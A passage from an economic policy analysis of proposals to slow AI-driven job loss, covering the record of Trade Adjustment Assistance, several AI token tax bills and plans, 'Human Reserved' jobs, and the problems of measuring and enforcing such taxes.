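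Farm production can easily move abroad even without a ban on machines. Florida growers still picked fresh winter tomatoes by hand in the 1960s. Their share of the American market fell from 57% in the 1963–64 season to 39% in 1970–71, as Mexican growers with cheaper labour expanded. Charlton and colleagues expect American fruit and vegetable farms to need more labour-saving machines to stay competitive as farm workers become scarcer. A tariff could protect such farms at home, but it would raise food prices and would not help them export.

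Lost learning and foreign competition are unlikely to both be serious problems for the same policy. A small country that slows automation alone has little effect on how fast robots improve, but it can easily lose factories to other countries. If all the large economies slowed automation together, firms would have less reason to move, but robot makers everywhere would sell fewer machines and learn more slowly.

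### Compensation promised and paid

Economists have long used Summers's argument to defend free trade, and the United States tried to put it into practice. In 1962, as it prepared to lower tariffs, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports. President John F. Kennedy had said those people "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

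Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials received 26 applications to the programme over more than six years and approved none. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission in charge interpreted this rule very strictly. It approved the first applications in November 1969.

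Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then President Ronald Reagan's administration became stricter and Congress reduced the payments. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009 but let it lapse in July 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting by March 2025, and the law did not allow officials to investigate them. Some workers who had already been approved, including about 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee, also lost their right to help because their employer had not dismissed them before the deadline.

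Politics explains much of this record. Richardson, an economist who studied the programme's early participants, lists reducing protectionist pressure among its goals. Leibenluft shows that Congress created or expanded it several times to win votes for trade bills. Once a bill had passed, the programme's supporters had less to bargain with. Workers displaced by machines may have even less influence, because firms can buy machines without a vote in Congress.

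Researchers disagree about how well the programme worked for people who did get help. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argued for closing the programme, cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones that found it did not improve participants' employment. Those evaluations compared participants with workers who seemed similar, but people with worse prospects may have been more likely to seek help.

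Benjamin Hyman avoided much of this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022). Some officials who investigated applications were more lenient than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Using records for 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by $50,000.

One part of the programme paid older workers who took a lower-paid job some of the difference in wages. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people on either side of the age limit and found that those eligible for the insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. Getting people back to work sooner would also shorten Levy Yeyati's queue.

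The evidence suggests that the programme's help had some value and that its main failing was reaching too few people. Its limited reach weakens Summers's case for speed wherever compensation depends on a later vote or on proof of why someone lost a job. But the same politicians would also have to design a pacing policy, enforce it and end it on time. Leibenluft recommends quick payments without complicated approval, and stronger unemployment insurance for everyone, which would not require workers to prove whether a machine, an import or a recession had cost them their jobs.

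Trade Adjustment Assistance was never that broad. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), a worker replaced by a machine in the United States would not qualify. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending the programme to workers displaced by technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations. In March 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced *H.R. 7805*, a bill to revive the programme.

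## Could these levers slow the use of AI at work?

Politicians and economists have proposed many taxes on AI since 2025, but few would slow its use at work for long, and some are not meant to. Several proposals promise both to raise money and to save jobs, although raising money requires firms to keep using AI and saving jobs requires some of them to delay using it.

### What the proposals are for

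Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, supports a tax on AI tokens and robots. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of an essay he published in August 2026, he writes that the tax would "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He would exempt uses he considers purely beneficial, such as making medicine and education cheaper. Economists told him in 2017 that a robot tax would lower growth. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes his answer that AI will make people rich enough to "afford a little inefficiency" in return for keeping their jobs.

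On 6 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill that includes a token tax, and the House referred the bill to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens they process and 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, says these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase when it is higher. The measure of unemployment includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

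Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that he wants two measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token. But a company that sells at the market price would nearly always pay the 3%, so for most sellers the "token tax" is a 3% sales tax. The token measure would yield more only if the tokens were worth over one and a half times the revenue, for instance because the company gave many of them away.

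*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposes a tax on AI to slow job losses and fund a public jobs programme modelled on the one Franklin Roosevelt created in the 1930s. Casar argues that slower adoption by big companies would be "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers time to adapt. He also wants the programme to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, but a 3% tax could not pay for that. A firm that replaced a clerk with $10,000 worth of AI a year would pay $300 in tax. If a public job costs $75,000 a year in pay and benefits, funding one would take 250 such replacements. Firms would also pay tax on AI that replaces nobody, and the rate would rise with unemployment, but it would have to rise enormously to fund a job for each one lost.

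The aims of raising money and slowing adoption also conflict, because the more a tax leads firms to cut their use of AI, the less money it raises. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the tax would raise little because its base is too small and too elastic, meaning that firms would cut back on AI or avoid the tax. Economists at the Brookings Institution, quoted by Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, expect an AI tax to slow adoption but doubt that it would do much to reduce the national debt.

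Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, is more worried about slowing AI too much. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, September 2026), he points out that American firms pay social security contributions for every worker but not for AI. He would correct this with a token tax that starts low and rises as the government learns how firms respond. He wants to stop firms from automating merely to save tax, but he wants the rate set carefully so it doesn't impede useful AI.

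In South Korea the argument has been mainly about income. In 2024 Lee Jae Myung, then opposition leader and now president, proposed a charge on AI and robots to maintain people's purchasing power if they lost their jobs. His concern resembles Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, that firms collectively lose customers when they automate. Two opponents at the think tank ITIF replied in The Korea Times that Korea's working-age population is shrinking, so it needs more automation to support its old people. That is a good argument against slowing AI in Korea generally, though it doesn't help a displaced 50-year-old whose skills no other employer wants. The two opponents would rather reward companies that adopt AI while keeping or adding staff.

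Other proposals are mainly about money. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI once, at 50%, and give the public part-ownership of them, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A tax on ownership doesn't make it more expensive to automate one more job. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax to protect government revenue and share it with countries that use AI but don't build it. The tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another, following Diamond and Mirrlees's rule against taxing production, but this would also exempt most of the AI that replaces workers.

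| Proposal | What it would tax | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | AI tokens and robots | Slow automation a little and pay for retraining and benefits |
| Casar | Token value or AI revenue | Delay layoffs and fund public jobs |
| Rajan | Tokens that firms use | Remove the tax advantage of AI over workers |
| Lee | AI and robots | Maintain purchasing power |
| Sanders | Ownership of large AI companies | Share the wealth from AI |
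| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens in final consumption | Protect government revenue |

Bills that would restrict AI for safety are a different lever. In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Employers could still automate work with any model already on the market, but the bill might delay some job losses if the models it held back could do more of people's work than existing ones.

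### Jobs that only people may do

Gates also wants to keep some jobs for people even where machines could do them, an idea he calls "Human Reserved". According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he would reserve some jobs permanently, and suggests childcare and jury service. He would reserve others temporarily, to protect people such as factory workers late in their careers who can't realistically start again in another trade. He can imagine reserving at most 40% of jobs at first, "in a very extreme form".

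Reserving a job for people bans the use of machines to do it, and bans can delay automation far longer than a small tax. Germany's ban on cigar machines lasted until the 1950s, but inspectors could see a cigar machine. It would be much harder to tell whether a bookkeeper had prepared a set of accounts or only signed what a program produced.

In schools and hospitals, Gates would let people use AI as long as a person stayed in charge. That rule may not protect many jobs. If AI lets one person do the work of four and demand stays the same, an employer could obey it and still cut three jobs in four. To save those jobs, a government would also have to set staffing levels, as the American dockworkers' contract does for semi-automated cranes. Axios also raises the problem of foreign competitors automating the work reserved for people. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*,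 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejects reserved jobs but says he would "sign the robot tax tomorrow" that Gates proposes.

Brazil's experience shows that a general promise of protection can have little effect. Its 1988 constitution gives workers a right to protection from automation "in the form of the law", but Congress never passed the law. When the country's chief prosecutor sued over this, the lower house listed 15 bills, the oldest from 1988, as proof that it had not been idle. In October 2025, the supreme court ruled unanimously that Congress had failed in its duty and gave it 24 months to act (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, 2025).

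The court also ruled that protection cannot mean limits on technological progress, because the constitution also promotes free enterprise and new technology. It mentions training and a stronger safety net as possible responses. It isn't clear whether the ruling allows a tax or a staffing rule. Both restrict firms' use of machines rather than invention, but a business challenging one would surely call it a limit on progress. Brazil's clause may therefore require Congress to help displaced workers without allowing it to slow displacement much.

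### A delay of days or weeks

A tax postpones automation only until falling prices cancel it out, and AI has been getting cheaper much faster than robots did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on various tests was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At the slowest of those rates, a 10% tax would delay a purchase by 16 days, and Casar's 3% tax would delay it by five. If the decline has since slowed so that prices only halve each year, the 10% tax would delay the purchase by about seven weeks.

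These figures apply to a fixed level of ability. Firms often move to better, more expensive models, and newer models may use many more tokens on each task. The cost of having AI do a whole job could therefore fall more slowly. Even so, the cost would have to fall very slowly for a tax of a few per cent to give workers time to retrain.

Raising the rate over time, as Rajan suggests, would lengthen the delay, but the increases would have to be steep. If the price of AI halves every year, holding the price including tax steady would require a tax of 100% after one year, 300% after two and 700% after three, far more than Rajan has in mind.

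A fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If the price halves every year, the tokens will cost $1.25 after three years, and the same $1 will be an 80% tax. A 10% tax would have fallen to 12.5 cents. But a fixed charge gives companies a strong reason to redefine the token, which is the problem Casar wants to avoid. A company that made each token twice as long would halve its tax for the same work.

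A small tax also causes no delay where a machine is already far cheaper than a person. Gates gives the example of a worker paid $20 an hour who loses out to a robot that costs $10 an hour. The tax would have to reach 100% before the robot cost as much as the worker.

A usage tax has one advantage over a tax on buying machines. A firm can avoid a robot tax by buying robots before it takes effect, but most firms rent AI and would pay a token tax for as long as they used it. So they would gain nothing by dismissing people early to beat a higher rate.

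### What a token measures

Governments in several countries want to tax AI but are having trouble defining what to tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Taxing tokens looks convenient because AI companies already count them to bill customers. However, Irwin and colleagues point out that a token is not a standard unit. Each company's software divides text into tokens in its own way, so the same sentence can be 20 tokens in one model and 25 in another, and the count also varies by language. They suggest separate rates for different families of models.

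Only the AI company sees the whole process by which its model produces an answer, so customers and auditors find it hard to check the number of tokens it reports. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models verify this number in three steps. The cloud companies would first test the reported number from outside. If that failed, they would charge tax on the average number of tokens such a model uses. As a last resort, they would examine the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues describe unsolved technical problems at every step.

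A tax office that counted tokens accurately still could not tell whether they had replaced a worker. Suppose a customer-service program takes over one person's job and handles 100 calls a day at 2,000 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens a day. An engineer whose employer does not plan to dismiss her may use 20 million tokens a day to write and test software. Under a flat tax per token, her employer would pay 100 times as much tax as the firm that cut a job.

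For now, most of the burden of a token tax would probably fall on AI that people use in their jobs. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that AI mainly supplements employees' tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues' ideal automation tax would fall only on tasks where people still have an advantage over machines, whereas a token tax would apply to AI use regardless of the task.

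Casar's bill makes the distinction only for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and run. A firm that runs one pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). But a firm rarely has to admit that purpose. It can say it installed the model to "improve service" and then not replace the people who leave. In an industry where a tenth of the staff leave each year, it could cut its workforce by more than a quarter in three years without dismissing anyone.

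Rajan's plan would base tax relief on what happens to workers instead of on what the AI does. Alongside the token tax, he suggests a tax credit for firms that provide extra training. A firm could claim a third of the credit for each year that the worker remains employed, at that firm or another. The government could let firms use the credit only to reduce their token tax, so those that adopted AI and trained people well would pay less than those that just cut jobs. Some firms would collect credits for people they never meant to dismiss, but a tax office can check whether someone has a job far more easily than it can judge the purpose of an AI program.

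### Foreign suppliers and downloadable models

Firms could also avoid the tax by buying AI abroad. Rajan admits that the American government can't track payments to foreign AI companies as easily as payments to domestic ones, but thinks it could solve this. European businesses already have to declare value-added tax themselves on services they buy from abroad, but most can reclaim it, so they lose nothing by being honest. A firm that couldn't reclaim a token tax would have more reason to hide what it bought.

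Taxing data centres avoids having to count tokens. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed ending tax breaks for American data centres and taxing their operators' receipts, and Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year and would spend most of it on things like housing and public land. But a call centre in Ohio can use AI that runs in Canada almost as easily as AI that runs nearby. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low taxes on investment, warns that proposals like Wyden's could push data centres overseas, as Leddy reports. American firms could then keep automating, and the US would have less of the AI industry to tax.

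A token tax is harder to apply to downloadable models because nobody bills for the tokens. A firm can copy a model, run it on its own computers and pay only for equipment, electricity and engineers. It loses little in quality. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the unresolved questions about a token tax.

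If the token tax were 3%, few firms would run their own models to avoid it. A bank that spends $10 million a year on tokens would save $300,000 in tax, which might not cover the salaries of the engineers it would need. At 50%, it would save $5 million. A government could therefore probably collect a low token tax, but avoidance would grow as the rate approached levels that might seriously slow automation. India's extra tax on mill cloth had the same weakness, since owners could put looms in small workshops that paid less tax.

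### Are firms slow enough already?

Some researchers think organisations will slow AI down even without a tax. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, an insurer with a model that can assess claims must still connect it to old records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and persuade managers to trust it.

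Surveys of American firms give this view some support. Rajan cites figures for May 2026 that show 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees using AI, against 37% of those with at least 250. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate for all firms at 19.8%, ranging from about 14% in retail to nearly 40% in the information industry. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. A firm counted as a user if it had used AI for anything in the previous two weeks. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of firms were using AI by the second quarter of 2026.

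Longer comparisons are less reliable because the survey's wording changed in November 2025. Until then, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts or job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so part of any increase between the two periods may come from the change in wording.

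The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how many jobs are at risk, because a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Even the weighted figure doesn't measure how many workers used AI or how many jobs it threatened.

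Rajan thinks the present calm may not last. Many large companies are still testing AI and putting off hiring and firing decisions until they know what it will cost them, but he expects competition to force them to adopt it more fully. If many of them decide at about the same time, adoption will move quickly from the flat start of the S-shaped curve to its steep middle. Similarly, AT&T took decades to automate its telephone exchanges across the country, but the changeover in each town took only minutes.

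New companies could also speed up the adoption of AI, since they have no old procedures to change. Rajan imagines a woman who wants to sell driftwood furniture and uses AI to do the work of a programmer and an accountant she could never have afforded. She displaces nobody and may later hire people. But if firms that start this way take customers from older ones with large office staffs, jobs could disappear even while the older firms remain cautious about AI.

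Organisations' slowness to adopt AI makes a pacing policy less urgent for now, but it also makes a token tax less useful. Something other than price is holding back a firm that can't yet fit AI into its work. A small tax would matter mainly to firms that can already use AI in their work and find it only slightly cheaper than people, and there may be few of them. If adoption suddenly speeds up, a government would want a measure it can tighten quickly, and Casar's automatic increases at least don't require another vote.

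### When office workers look for manual jobs

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that whether a government should tax AI depends on whose pay AI lowers. Their model has cognitive workers, who mostly work in offices, and manual workers, and AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, the same difficulty that Guerreiro and colleagues use to justify a robot tax.

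As long as office workers earn more than manual workers, some of them would cut their hours to collect help meant for manual workers. AI makes this less tempting by lowering office pay, so the government can give manual workers more help. In the model, subsidising AI is therefore the better policy while this pay gap lasts.

But suppose AI improves until office work pays $18 an hour and manual work $24. Office workers need the help, and a manual worker could qualify for it by working 30 hours instead of 40. More AI would widen the pay gap, so the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work. A universal basic income would not change this result. Growiec and colleagues place the turning point at the moment when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and they think it could come soon.

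The model does not produce a tax rate, and it leaves out most of the hardship that makes people want to slow automation. Nobody in it spends months out of work or runs out of savings, and nobody can switch from one kind of work to the other. The result would also weaken if robots began to lower manual pay as fast as AI lowered office pay. The model is mainly useful as a warning that a tax on AI could at first protect people who are already better paid.

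It also suggests that unemployment may be the wrong trigger. If displaced accountants quickly found work as drivers and care assistants at half their old pay, the unemployment rate would hardly move, and Casar's tax would stay at 3% even as office pay collapsed. Casar's trigger responds to a shortage of jobs. The trigger in Growiec and colleagues' model would instead be the gap between office and manual wages, which a government could also measure every month.
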